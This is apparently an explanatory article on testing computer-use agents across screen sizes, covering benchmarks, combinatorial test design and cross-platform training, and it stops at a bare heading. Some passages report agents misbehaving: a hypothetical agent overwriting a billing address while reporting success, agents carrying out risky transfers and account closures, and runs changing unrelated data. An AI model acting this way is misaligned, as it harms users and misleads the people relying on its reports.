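# Reliability of computer-use agents across screen sizes: how it fails and how to test it before deployment

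## What computer-use agents do and why screen size matters

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It receives pictures of the screen and responds with clicks, keystrokes, scrolls and taps. A person gives it a goal in ordinary language, such as updating a customer's record, and the agent works out the steps. Researchers also call it a GUI agent, after "graphical user interface".

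Programs that click buttons existed long before computer-use agents. Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, dates from 2004. A Selenium script follows fixed steps and finds each button by a label in the page's code, so it tends to break when a designer moves or renames something. Agents that work from images of the screen came to market two decades later. *Computer Using AI is Solved* (Furze, 2026) dates Anthropic's first version to October 2024 and OpenAI's Operator to January 2025.

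An agent that works from a picture of the page doesn't need the page's code, but it depends on the page's appearance, which varies. Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, point out that layouts differ between devices and that elements move while a program runs. People adapt to these changes, usually without noticing. An agent may fail to adapt, so its success on a laptop is weak evidence that it will work on a phone.

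### One step of the loop

Suppose a customer asks an agent to change the delivery address on an online shop's account page. On a desktop computer, the page fills a wide browser window and shows the saved addresses in the middle, each with an "Edit" link beside it. The agent carries out one step as follows.

1. The harness takes a screenshot, often shrinks it, and sends it to the AI model with the instruction and a record of earlier steps. The harness is the software around the model; it also carries out actions and limits the number of steps.
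2. The model chooses what to do next, here to open the home address for editing, and finds the point in the screenshot that matches "the Edit link beside the home address". This matching of a description to a point is called grounding.
3. The model returns an action, for instance a left click 840 pixels from the left edge and 410 from the top.
4. The harness performs the click, after converting the point to the real screen's coordinates if it had shrunk the image.
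5. The page opens a form, the harness takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again.

The whole task might take ten such steps, including clearing the street field, typing the new street, doing the same for the postcode, pressing "Save" and looking for a confirmation. It ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches its step limit. Because the model works from still images, it can't detect anything that happens between a screenshot and the click that follows until it receives the next screenshot.

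On a phone, the same task in the same account takes different steps. The address list may be behind an unlabelled icon of three short lines, and a pencil icon may replace the word "Edit". The form is longer than the screen, so the agent has to scroll, and when it taps the street field, a keyboard covers the "Save" button. People who own phones handle this easily, but every extra step gives the agent another chance to go wrong.

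### Three changes that "a different screen size" lumps together

Resolution is the width and height of a screen or screenshot in pixels. Software usually lays out a page in its own units instead, and display scaling is the ratio of physical pixels to these units. A ratio of 3 is common on phones. The viewport is the area available to a page or app, which may be smaller than the screen. Many websites have a responsive layout, which rearranges, collapses or hides elements when the viewport's width crosses set thresholds.

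The table shows the arithmetic for one "Save" button that is 120 units wide, on a page that fills the screen.

| Screen | Resolution | Display scaling | Viewport width in units | Button width in pixels | Button's share of screen width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary monitor | 1920×1080 | 1 | 1,920 | 120 | 6% |
| 4K monitor, scaled | 3840×2160 | 2 | 1,920 | 240 | 6% |
| 4K monitor, unscaled | 3840×2160 | 1 | 3,840 | 120 | 3% |
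| Phone | 1170×2532 | 3 | 390 | 360 | 31% |

The scaled 4K monitor shows the same page as the ordinary monitor, only sharper, because it has more pixels. If the harness shrinks both screenshots to 1,280 pixels across, the button is 80 pixels wide in each, and the model receives nearly the same image without the extra sharpness.

Turning scaling off on the 4K monitor doesn't change the pixel count, but it makes every element smaller relative to the screen. In the shrunken screenshot, the button is now 40 pixels wide and its text is half as tall, so the model has fewer pixels to read the text from and a smaller target to click.

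Most responsive sites switch to their narrow layout on the phone because its 390-unit viewport is below their cutoff width, even though its screen has more than half as many pixels across as the ordinary monitor. A desktop user can trigger the same switch by narrowing the browser window, without changing the screen.

These changes should cause different failures. Lost detail leads to misread text, and small elements lead to clicks that miss their target. A rearranged page can make an agent fail even if it reads and clicks perfectly, because the control it needs is not on the screen and it has to work out where the designer put it. An evaluator who runs a task on a desktop and then on a phone changes the pixels, element size and layout at once, and also switches from mouse to touch. If the phone run fails, the evaluator can't tell from the comparison whether to send the model larger screenshots,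 enlarge the interface or pick another model.

### Capability and reliability

A single successful run shows that an agent is capable of a task. The agent is reliable only if it completes the task every time, under ordinary variation, without causing harm. Suppose an agent changes a customer's delivery address correctly nine times in ten, but the tenth time overwrites the billing address and reports success. A demonstration would probably look flawless, but a shop with a thousand such requests a day would have about a hundred billing addresses overwritten daily.

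Most published scores are averages, which don't show how consistently an agent completes each task. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks, reports that Anthropic averages five runs over 361 tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a widely used test of desktop agents. An average of 85% could describe an agent that always completes the same 85% of tasks and always fails the rest, or one that completes each task 85% of the time. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it always completes, but it would need to check the second agent's work on every task.

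Harm needs to be measured separately. For its September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI tested models on computer-use tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, where a lower score is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 2.4%. Adding an automatic review of the agent's actions lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 4.3%, so much of the improvement was possible without changing the model.

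### Where agents stand in December 2026

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the original OSWorld benchmark in 2024. Its tasks run in real desktop programs. Most are short, such as filling the background layer of an image with green, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimates that only about 12% need more than 20 steps. The first agents completed at most about 12% of OSWorld's tasks. Users reported about 300 faults in the benchmark, by XLANG Lab's count, and OSWorld-Verified is the repaired version. On OSWorld-Verified, R&D World (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 85.0%, and Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at 86.1%. The human baseline on the original test was 72.36%, according to *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026).

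With scores this high, the test had little left to measure, and in June 2026 the lab published a much harder one. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as tasks in the earlier test. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, which are requests from the model to the harness. In one task, the agent files an expense claim, which requires it to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, react to an email that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting.

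The benchmark produces two scores, and much of the confusion about the state of the field comes from mixing them up. Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI defines binary accuracy, or full completion, as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints passed. An agent that fills in the expense claim perfectly but never submits it could get a partial score of over 90% on that task, but the task would not count as fully completed.

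In June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Much higher figures were circulating by August, but most were partial scores. Simular's agent Sai had a partial score of 73%, and Steel.dev gives its full completion rate as 28.25%. Cross reported the 73% as a success rate and concluded that Sai could handle roughly three-quarters of the tasks without human help.

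| Agent | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Simular Sai | OSWorld 2.0 | 28.25% | 73.0% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | OSWorld 2.0, modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks only | – | 72.6% | OpenAI |

The highest full-completion rate for OSWorld 2.0 is 44.33%, from Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort, with a partial score of 77.67%. It is listed on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. The leaderboard also lists the same model at the same effort with scores of 31.43% and 68.31%. Different releases of the benchmark may explain the gap, since tasks and grading changed between June and August. The harness also affects scores, and Opus 4.8 rose from 18.52% to 20.6% when it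 could send its actions in batches.

The newest scores came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presented on 9 November. The table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page puts it at 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. These are partial scores on the offline tasks, and the table has no full-completion column. They are also not directly comparable with the summer's figures. GPT-6 Astra scores about seven points higher in Anthropic's table than in its own launch table, so some of the apparent progress must come from the new version of the test or from the settings.

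Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3% isn't enough to determine how many tasks it finishes, because failed tasks also earn credit. The paired figures above imply that failed tasks earned an average of 43% of their credit for Opus 4.8 and about 60% for the better Opus 5 entry. If Fable 5.2's failed tasks also earn 60%, it finishes about 73% of the tasks. If they earn 80%, as they might if a stronger agent fails later and by less, it finishes a little under half.

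OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and promises better computer use in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at under a third of the cost. In Snorkel AI's listing for version 1.1 of that exam, GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first, with 47.5% of tasks passed, and Fable 5.2 ranks second, with 46.9%.

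Furze wrote in September, after the releases of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". He already relied on a browser agent to manage parts of his website, update course materials and handle business administration. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era in which people need never click or type again unless they want to (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Measurements of basic skill support some of this optimism. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding in professional software, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

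The case against agents' reliability rests on longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents rarely had trouble with basic control of the interface, but they dropped constraints that the user had stated, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. On the longest workflows, full completion fell almost to zero. More time did not always help, as GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150 steps or 500. Stronger models have since at least doubled the rate of full completion, but the best published figures still leave more than half of the tasks unfinished. Furze's verdict fits short tasks on a desktop computer well, but not hours of unchecked work.

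Neither side offers much evidence about screen size. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which tested an agent that could bypass the interface with typed commands, gives OSWorld 2.0's default screen as an Ubuntu desktop at 1920×1080. Steel.dev notes the same resolution for Anthropic's runs of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and for Google's of Gemini 4 Argon. OSWorld 2.0 also hosts its own copies of websites, partly to keep their layouts fixed. These conditions make comparisons between models fair, but they also mean that a partial score of 89.3% covers only desktop tasks, with no phone, tablet or narrow window.

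## Deciding which screens and tasks to test

Published benchmarks mostly use one desktop screen, so an evaluator who needs results for other screens has to choose which ones to test. The evaluator starts with a deployment description, a written list of the conditions in which the agent will work. Without one, a team tends to test on whatever laptops it already has.

### Describing where the agent will work

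If an agent runs in a browser on the operator's own server, the operator can set one viewport for every task and needs to test only that one. An agent that runs on customers' devices has to work on whatever screens they have.

Suppose the online shop wants its address-changing agent to run in customers' own browsers. Its description might contain these entries (the figures are invented).

| Item | Entry | Where the shop finds it |
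|---|---|---|
| Devices | Phones 61% of sessions, computers 34%, tablets 5% | Web analytics |
| Viewport width | 360 to 1,920 units | Web analytics |
| Display scaling | 1 to 3 | Web analytics |
| Orientation, split screen | Phones upright; tablets both ways, sometimes split | Changes of viewport during a session |
| Browser zoom, text size | Mostly default; about 2% of customers enlarge | Customer survey |
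| Theme and language | Light and dark; English and German | Browser and account settings |
| Apps | Account, order and returns pages | Product team |
| Account content | 1 to 14 saved addresses | Customer database |
| Permitted actions | Read orders, edit addresses; never pay or close an account | Company policy |

The team should count combinations of settings, because separate percentages don't show how often settings occur together. If 61% of sessions are on phones and 40% use the dark theme, anywhere from 1% to 40% of sessions could be on phones with the dark theme. The team can leave out very rare settings, but not those whose users would suffer most from a failure, such as high zoom for people with low vision.

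Testers can easily forget that the content of a user's account may affect whether an agent succeeds. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled the same phone apps with different users' content and gave six fairly small open models the same tasks. Success rates differed by up to 9.31 percentage points between the best- and worst-served users. One model, MAI-UI, had an average success rate of 53.4%, but it succeeded for every user on only 25.8% of the tasks. In recordings of real phone use, an agent that was supposed to check a delivery chose the seller's name instead of the "Track package" button. The shop therefore needs some test accounts with one saved address and others with a dozen.

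Theme, font and language matter too. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) ran seven agents more than 10,000 times on simple tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, while changing the apps' appearance and content. The success rate of Kimi-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, ranged from 4% to 63% across versions of the same apps. *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026) also varies theme and language, and *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes smaller text and a rotated screen.

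The harness should enforce the list of permitted actions, because the model may not refuse risky ones. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave agents risky tasks in simulated apps, including large transfers and account closures, and found no explicit refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google has since replaced, completed most of the tasks.

Tasks should reflect what people ask for. *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) based its 557 tasks on everyday phone tasks collected from 15 volunteers. The shop could draw 40 tasks from its support tickets, mostly frequent requests, plus a few rare ones that could do harm, such as deleting an address that an open order still needs. The set should also include long tasks. The best model in *AppSim-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 58.87% of tasks that take a person up to five steps but 28.15% of those that take eleven or more. Newer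 models have since overtaken it.

### Choosing widths on both sides of a layout change

Most neighbouring screen widths give a page the same layout, so a few well-chosen widths can represent the rest. NIST's 2010 guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing* describes a common method of finding the points where a program's behaviour should change and testing at and just beside each one. Programmers often make mistakes at these points, such as writing "less than 300" when they mean "at most 300".

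For a page that changes layout at a width of 768 units, the natural widths to test are 767 and 768. The wide layout is at its narrowest at 768, so labels wrap and buttons crowd together. At 767, the menu may have collapsed behind an icon. Testing only at 390 and 1,920 would miss the crowded layout.

The best source for these thresholds, which designers call breakpoints, is the site's or app's own code. If the team can't see the code, published values are a reasonable guess. Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building websites, has default breakpoints at 576, 768, 992, 1,200 and 1,400 units. For Android apps, Android Developers' *Use window size classes* sets width limits at 600, 840, 1,200 and 1,600 units. Nearly all upright phones are less than 600 units wide, and 93.73% of upright tablets are between 600 and 840. The height limits are 480 and 900 units. Almost every phone held sideways is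 less than 480 units high, which leaves little room for a form once the keyboard opens.

These classes describe the window, not the device, so a tablet in split screen can show the phone layout. The layout can also change during a task when someone rotates or unfolds the device.

Accessibility rules supply a lower limit for the screen widths to test. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.10 Reflow (Level AA)* explains a web standard that requires pages to be readable and usable at 320 CSS pixels wide without scrolling in two directions. Zooming a 1,280-pixel-wide browser window to 400% leaves this width, so a desktop user can get the phone layout while using a mouse. Tables, maps and some toolbars are exempt, so an agent may have to scroll sideways to find one column of an order list.

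### Covering combinations without running them all

Suppose the shop's pages have one breakpoint, at 768 units. The team picks five viewport widths: 390 for a common phone, 767 and 768 for the breakpoint, and 1,280 and 1,920 for computers. With three display scalings, two themes and two languages, there are 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 configurations. If the agent attempts each of the 40 tasks five times in every configuration, the full test takes 60 × 40 × 5 = 12,000 runs.

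Pairwise testing reduces the number of configurations by requiring only that every pair of values from different factors occur together at least once. For example, German must occur with each width, and the dark theme with each scaling. Five widths and three scalings form 15 pairs, and each configuration covers only one of them, so a plan needs at least 15 configurations. The following grid reaches that minimum, with one configuration in each cell.

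| Viewport width | Scaling 1 | Scaling 2 | Scaling 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | Light, German | Light, English | Dark, English |
| 767 | Dark, English | Light, German | Light, English |
| 768 | Light, English | Dark, German | Light, German |
| 1,280 | Dark, German | Light, English | Dark, English |
| 1,920 | Light, English | Dark, English | Dark, German |

Every row and column contains both themes and both languages, and each theme occurs with each language. The test now takes 15 × 40 × 5 = 3,000 runs.

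Adding a factor can require few or no extra tests. If the team adds a choice between normal and large text, the full set doubles to 120 configurations, but 15 can still cover every pair. A sixth width would add three configurations to those 15. The reduction is greater when there are more combinations. In NIST's example of an Android app, nine device options make 172,800 configurations, and 29 of them cover all pairs.

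Some combinations of width and scaling rarely occur in practice. Few phones have a scaling of 1, and a 1,920-unit window at a scaling of 3 needs a screen 5,760 pixels wide. If the team deletes those two cells, it also loses its only German tests at 390 and 1,920 units. ACTS, a free tool from NIST, avoids this by taking a list of combinations to exclude and arranging the remaining tests around them. This grid is small enough to fix by hand. If the team switches the remaining dark cells at 390 and 1,920 units from English to German, 13 configurations cover every realistic pair.

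Pairwise coverage misses failures that need three values at once. The grid has no dark German screen at 767 units, so it can't reveal a button that becomes hard to see only when a long German label, the dark theme and the narrow layout coincide. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value caused roughly 40% of the failures in a web server, and a combination of two caused another 30%. Testing all pairs could miss the remaining 30% or so. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also warns that pairs are not enough. In the shop's original set of 60, covering every combination of three values takes 30 configurations and 6,000 runs.

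Those statistics come from conventional programs, which usually fail whenever the triggering conditions occur. An agent may fail one time in five under identical conditions, so testing a pair of values in a single configuration is less likely to reveal a problem. When a cell shows a problem, the team still has to find the cause with a paired test, which runs the same task under two conditions that differ in one value.

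The grid also gives rare screens as much weight as common ones. Before quoting an overall success rate, the team should weight each configuration by its share of sessions. If the most common configuration isn't in the grid, the team should add it.

### Emulators, recreated apps and physical devices

An emulator imitates a phone on a computer. A recreated app copies a commercial app's screens and behaviour but uses made-up data. On a physical device, the agent can use the real app with a live account. Wu and colleagues measured the costs in the table when they compared their recreated apps with AndroidWorld, a widely used test on an emulated phone.

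| | Emulator | Recreated apps | Physical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 4.5 GB of memory and 78 seconds to start each phone | About 400 MB and 3 seconds, plus the work of building the apps | A phone and accounts for every parallel run |
| Repeatability | High where the tester can reset the app's data | High, since each run starts from the same data | Low, since adverts, recommendations and accounts change |
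| Realism | Real Android, but some commercial apps restrict emulators | Familiar screens, without live feeds, delays or fraud checks | Real apps, accounts and consequences |

Recreated apps can look convincing. Feng and colleagues showed people matched screenshots of real and recreated apps, and in 46.3% of cases the viewers couldn't decide which was real. Differences in data are harder to see. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) and *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) both argue that emulated tests tend to use simplified situations and don't fully capture the account histories and business rules of real apps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues, finds little research on how faithfully test environments reproduce real ones.

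*HyMobileAgent* (Hy Vision Team, 2026) reports that its agent completed 82.6% of AndroidWorld's tasks but 42.0% of the team's own 150 tasks on physical phones. This gap can't be attributed to the phones alone, because the two tests differ in many other ways. AndroidWorld uses system tools and simple open-source apps, and a script checks the result. The team's test uses live Chinese services, and human annotators judge each run. A third of its tasks take place in mini-programs, which are small apps inside a larger one such as WeChat, and another third span several apps.

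The drop also varies greatly between models. Gemini 3.1 fell from 80.2% to 52.0%, while UI-Venus 1.5 fell from 77.6% to 9.7%. Slow or awkward hardware would probably affect all models more equally, so unfamiliar apps and harder tasks are a more likely explanation. These can change scores substantially even when the device stays the same. AppSim-Bench used the same screen size and Android version throughout, yet its leading models completed about 60% of tasks in Chinese apps and about 40% in English ones.

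Isolating the effect of hardware would require running the same tasks, with the same app versions and account data, on an emulator and a phone. Wu and colleagues came closer to this by running 59 matching tasks in their recreated apps and in the real apps on a Redmi phone. A small model completed 33.9% of the tasks in simulation and 32.2% on the phone. After further training, it completed 76.7% in simulation and 72.9% on the phone. The researchers chose tasks that the model could pass at least some of the time in simulation, and left out those with irreversible consequences. They tested only one phone and one small model, so the gap could be bigger elsewhere, but their results are much better evidence about simulation than HyMobileAgent's two scores.

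The shop could sensibly run the grid in emulated browsers, which can reproduce each width, scaling and theme exactly, and then repeat perhaps ten tasks on a few physical phones. The phones would reveal problems with keyboards, logins and slow responses. While training its agent, the Hy Vision Team found that physical phones often lagged or responded erratically, which emulators rarely did.

### Setting thresholds and holding tests back

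The team should write down its acceptance thresholds before the first run, because people who have already seen a score of 91% can easily decide that 90% was always good enough. It should also write down what counts as a pass, the step limit and how to treat runs that fail because the website was down.

Each configuration needs its own minimum success rate, because the overall average can be high even when the agent often fails in one of them. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time in 14 configurations and 60% of the time in the fifteenth, its unweighted average is 94.5%, but customers using the fifteenth see it fail 40% of the time.

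The shop needs a separate limit on harm, based on what it can tolerate, because a high success rate doesn't guarantee a low rate of harm. Across the nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested, 4.7% to 14.5% of runs changed something unrelated to the task, and the more successful agents didn't always make fewer such changes.

The team will probably adjust the prompt, the screenshot size or the harness as results come in. An adjustment can improve results on the tasks used for tuning without helping on others, so the team should set aside some tasks and layouts that it doesn't use for tuning. The shop might tune on 30 of its 40 tasks and reserve ten, including several on the returns pages, which the agent never opens in the other 30. A reserved width also needs to produce a layout that wasn't used for tuning. On the shop's site, the page would look much the same at 1,400 units wide as at 1,280.

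Researchers who train agents take similar precautions. Wu and colleagues kept 256 test templates separate from 160 training templates and filled them with varying names, values and account data. Park and colleagues tested their training method on users whose content the model had not seen, and it raised task success from 55.1% to 64.5%. If the team changes the agent in response to the results, it needs new tasks for the next test, because a reserved set loses its value when reused after such changes.

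## Choosing a model: what training carries from one platform to another

Once the team has chosen its screens and tasks, it needs a model that can handle them. The online shop's customers use phones, computers and tablets, so the shop needs to know how well skills a model learned on one kind of device work on another. The ability to read text and find buttons carries over fairly well, but gestures and knowledge of particular apps less so. Training on one platform can also make a model worse on another.

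### How a model learns to use a screen

Most computer-use agents start from a general model that can interpret images and follow instructions. Developers then train it on two kinds of interface data.

A grounding pair combines a screenshot with a description of one element, such as "the zoom tool", and that element's position. Developers can produce these pairs by the million, because a program that draws a web page can also record where each button is. *Ferret-UI Lite* (2025), which describes a small agent that runs on the user's device, draws on at least nine public collections of grounding pairs and recorded tasks. The agent's developers first had to convert them all to one format.

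A recorded action sequence, or trajectory, contains the screenshot and action at every step of a whole task. Stronger models often supply the recordings. In *UI-MOPD*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Kimi K2.6 perform desktop tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro perform phone tasks. They discarded trajectories that ran longer than 40 steps, that included actions their own model couldn't perform, or that Gemini judged unsuccessful. Adding cleaned public recordings brought the total to roughly 10,000 trajectories.

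Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the recorded action at each step of successful runs, so its training data includes few of the situations its own mistakes will create. If every recording of the address task opens the right form on the first try, the model has no example of how to get back from the wrong one.

Reinforcement learning helps fill this gap. The model attempts tasks in working software, a checker scores the results, and training makes the actions from better attempts more likely. A common method compares a group of attempts at the same task, but the model learns nothing if they all succeed or all fail. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will fail all eight in a group 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore run extra attempts in *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* and, if the results in a group are all the same, swap in an attempt with the opposite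 result. With 32 attempts, for example, the chance of finding no success falls to about 3%.

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models from November whose training combines all these methods. Training starts with grounding pairs and over four million recorded steps. It continues with long tasks whose results a program has checked, and ends with reinforcement learning on desktops and websites together.

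### What carries over

Desktop programs, websites and phone apps all use written labels, familiar icons such as a magnifying glass for search, and similar forms, with a name beside each field and a button at the end. They also share some actions. *ScaleCUA* (2025), which trains one agent for all three, lists clicking, typing and waiting for every platform, long presses only for phones, and right-clicks, double-clicks and keyboard shortcuts only for desktops and websites. The same intention can also require different actions on different platforms.

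| Intention | Computer | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| Go back | Close a window or click the browser's back arrow | Press the system's back button or swipe from the edge |
| See more options for an item | Right-click | Long press |
| Find out what an icon does | Hover over it with the pointer | Often no equivalent |
| Move down a page | Scroll down | Swipe up |
| Enter text | Type on a physical keyboard | Type on an on-screen keyboard, which covers part of the page |
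| Take in the whole screen | Wide image, such as 1920×1080 | Tall image, such as 1080×2400 |

Grounding carries over best. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual GUI Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, to find elements on phone screens. Its accuracy on desktop icons rose from 58.6% to 73.6%, although the training included no desktop examples. *K^2-Agent* (2026) reports 91.3% on ScreenSpot-v2, a grounding test that covers phones, desktops and websites, for a model fine-tuned only on Android. This is limited evidence of transfer, because a general model can reach that level without the Android data. Lian and colleagues measured 91.27% on the same test for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking before they trained it.

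Some working habits carry over too. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) describes a model that gave up less easily in other software after training on artificial websites. When it had to find Arabic in a list of languages, it typed, scrolled, cleared the box and tried again until it succeeded. The researchers chose cases where the original model failed in every run and the trained one succeeded in every run, so the examples don't show how often this happens. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent trained in a simulated environment without scrolling, typing or waiting still performed some of these actions correctly on real interfaces.

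Knowledge of particular apps is harder to replace. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), training on eight applications that don't appear in OSWorld raised a model's success rate on OSWorld from 24.2% to 27.4%. Training that also covered OSWorld's applications raised it to 40.2%. That training set was also larger, so familiarity with the applications may not explain the whole difference. The agent could also type commands, which differ between programs more than buttons do. Even so, a high score in office software is weak evidence that a model will handle the shop's returns page.

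Improvements to the harness may also carry over between platforms. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites a harness tuned on OSWorld, which runs on Linux. The harness raised GPT-5's score on a Windows test by 13.87 points. However, Linux and Windows are both desktop systems, and the survey describes the evidence on transfer between platforms as unsettled.

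### When training on one platform harms another

Lian and colleagues compared ways of training the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to use desktops and phones. They used 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 117 phone tasks from MobileWorld.

| Training | Desktop success | Phone success |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 33.9% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, desktop only | 35.8% | 0% |
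| Supervised fine-tuning, phone only | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, both mixed | 35.0% | 6.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, both mixed | 35.9% | 9.4% |
| Merging specialist models (TIES method) | 36.8% | 0% |
| UI-MOPD | 38.2% | 12.0% |

Desktop training raised the model's desktop score slightly but left it unable to complete phone tasks. A company that looked only at OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, would have concluded that the model had improved. Phone training, by contrast, helped on both platforms.

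*MAGA* (2026) offers an explanation for the trouble with merging, which combines the parameters of separately trained models. Merging does little harm when the specialist models predict the same action, but if they predict different details, such as where to click, the merged model can drift away from the specialist trained on the platform in use.

For UI-MOPD, their own method, Lian and colleagues first fine-tuned two larger models as separate specialist teachers, one on desktop recordings and one on phone recordings. The smaller "student" then chose its own actions on both platforms and was penalised according to how far its choices departed from those of the teacher for each platform. Researchers call this on-policy distillation because the student learns from situations that its own actions lead to.

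Suppose the student needs to leave a page on a phone. It gives a probability of 60% to tapping the corner, as if closing a window, 30% to the back button and 10% to something else. The phone teacher gives these options 10%, 80% and 10%. Treating each action as a single choice, the penalty is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.78.

The penalty would be zero if the student and teacher agreed, so training pushes the student towards the back button. The method drops the penalty on tasks where the student already scores well, so the student is free to find better solutions than the teacher's.

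Matching the teacher to the platform made a difference. With the two teachers assigned at random, the student scored 36.4% on desktop tasks and 9.4% on phone tasks. With a single teacher for both platforms, it scored 35.9% and 8.7%. But the phone results rest on few successes. The rise from 7.7% to 12.0% is about five tasks, and phone-only training did better than UI-MOPD by about one task.

Model size may matter more than the method. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 44.4% on desktops and 16.2% on phones after plain mixed fine-tuning. Specialists of that size scored 46.3% and 16.2%, so mixing lowered performance very little. Interference may therefore be a greater risk for small models, which companies choose when they want an agent to run cheaply or on the customer's own device.

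Xu and colleagues at Alibaba ran into interference between platforms while using reinforcement learning to train GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of models for desktops, phones and browsers. In a mixed batch, phone tasks may push a parameter up while desktop tasks push it down, so the two changes partly cancel. The researchers instead train on one kind of device at a time and rotate between them. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter version, scores fluctuated under mixed training but stayed stable when the model trained on phones and then switched to desktops. The test included only one switch, so it doesn't establish how well the model retains phone skills over many rotations.

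Joint training doesn't always cause such trouble. *NorthCUA Technical Report* found gains on both desktop and web tasks, at all three model sizes, after fine-tuning on long tasks and joint reinforcement learning. Desktops and websites both use a mouse and keyboard, so training on one is less likely to conflict with training on the other. The NorthCUA models don't cover phones.

Developers may also add platforms one after another as new data arrives. Liu and colleagues trained their small model on phones, then desktops, then websites. With GUI-Actor, an existing method based on supervised fine-tuning, adding the web data lowered accuracy on phone text from 91.2% to 87.6%. Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model guesses each element's position four times and is rewarded for accuracy, with a bonus for guesses that are spread out and whose boxes are distinct. The bonus is meant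 to keep the model from settling on the positions and sizes typical of its latest data. After all three stages, the method reached 83.5% on ScreenSpot-V2, against 80.3% for the best existing method they tried. On the older ScreenSpot-V1, the figures were 81.7% and 77.1%.

The same researchers also trained a model on 1080p screens and then on screens of up to 4K. On the high-resolution screens of ScreenSpot-Pro, the model's accuracy was 16.1% before this training, 16.7% after training with the existing method and 19.0% with theirs. The second stage used a different dataset as well as larger screens, so the small gain can't be attributed to resolution alone. A larger model with more training data reached 47.5%.

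All these experiments used open models that score far below the leaders. They show that interference can happen, but not how much it affects the leading commercial models.

### Whether the tests included new layouts

A model can do well on new tasks without having adapted to a new layout. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) describes research on generalisation to unfamiliar tasks, websites and apps, but an unfamiliar app can appear on a phone the same size as those used in training.

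| Work | What the researchers tested | What was new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| *Continual GUI Agents* | Finding single elements on phone, desktop and web screenshots | Mostly further examples of trained platforms; desktops and websites were new after the phone stage |
| *UI-MOPD* | Whole tasks on desktops and phones | Further tasks in the environments that supplied the training tasks |
| *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* | Whole tasks and single elements on desktops, phones and websites | Further examples of trained platforms |

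None of the three changed the layout while keeping the task the same, so the shop can't use their scores to predict what happens when its menu collapses at 767 units. Liu and colleagues list layout changes, dark mode and other languages as future work. Xu and colleagues varied window arrangements and resolutions in their artificial training screens, which may help, but they didn't measure the effect separately. A team also can't count on extra training to fix a weakness, because fine-tuning on zoomed pages has failed. Other researchers have, however, trained agents to reveal hidden elements.

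### Rare actions

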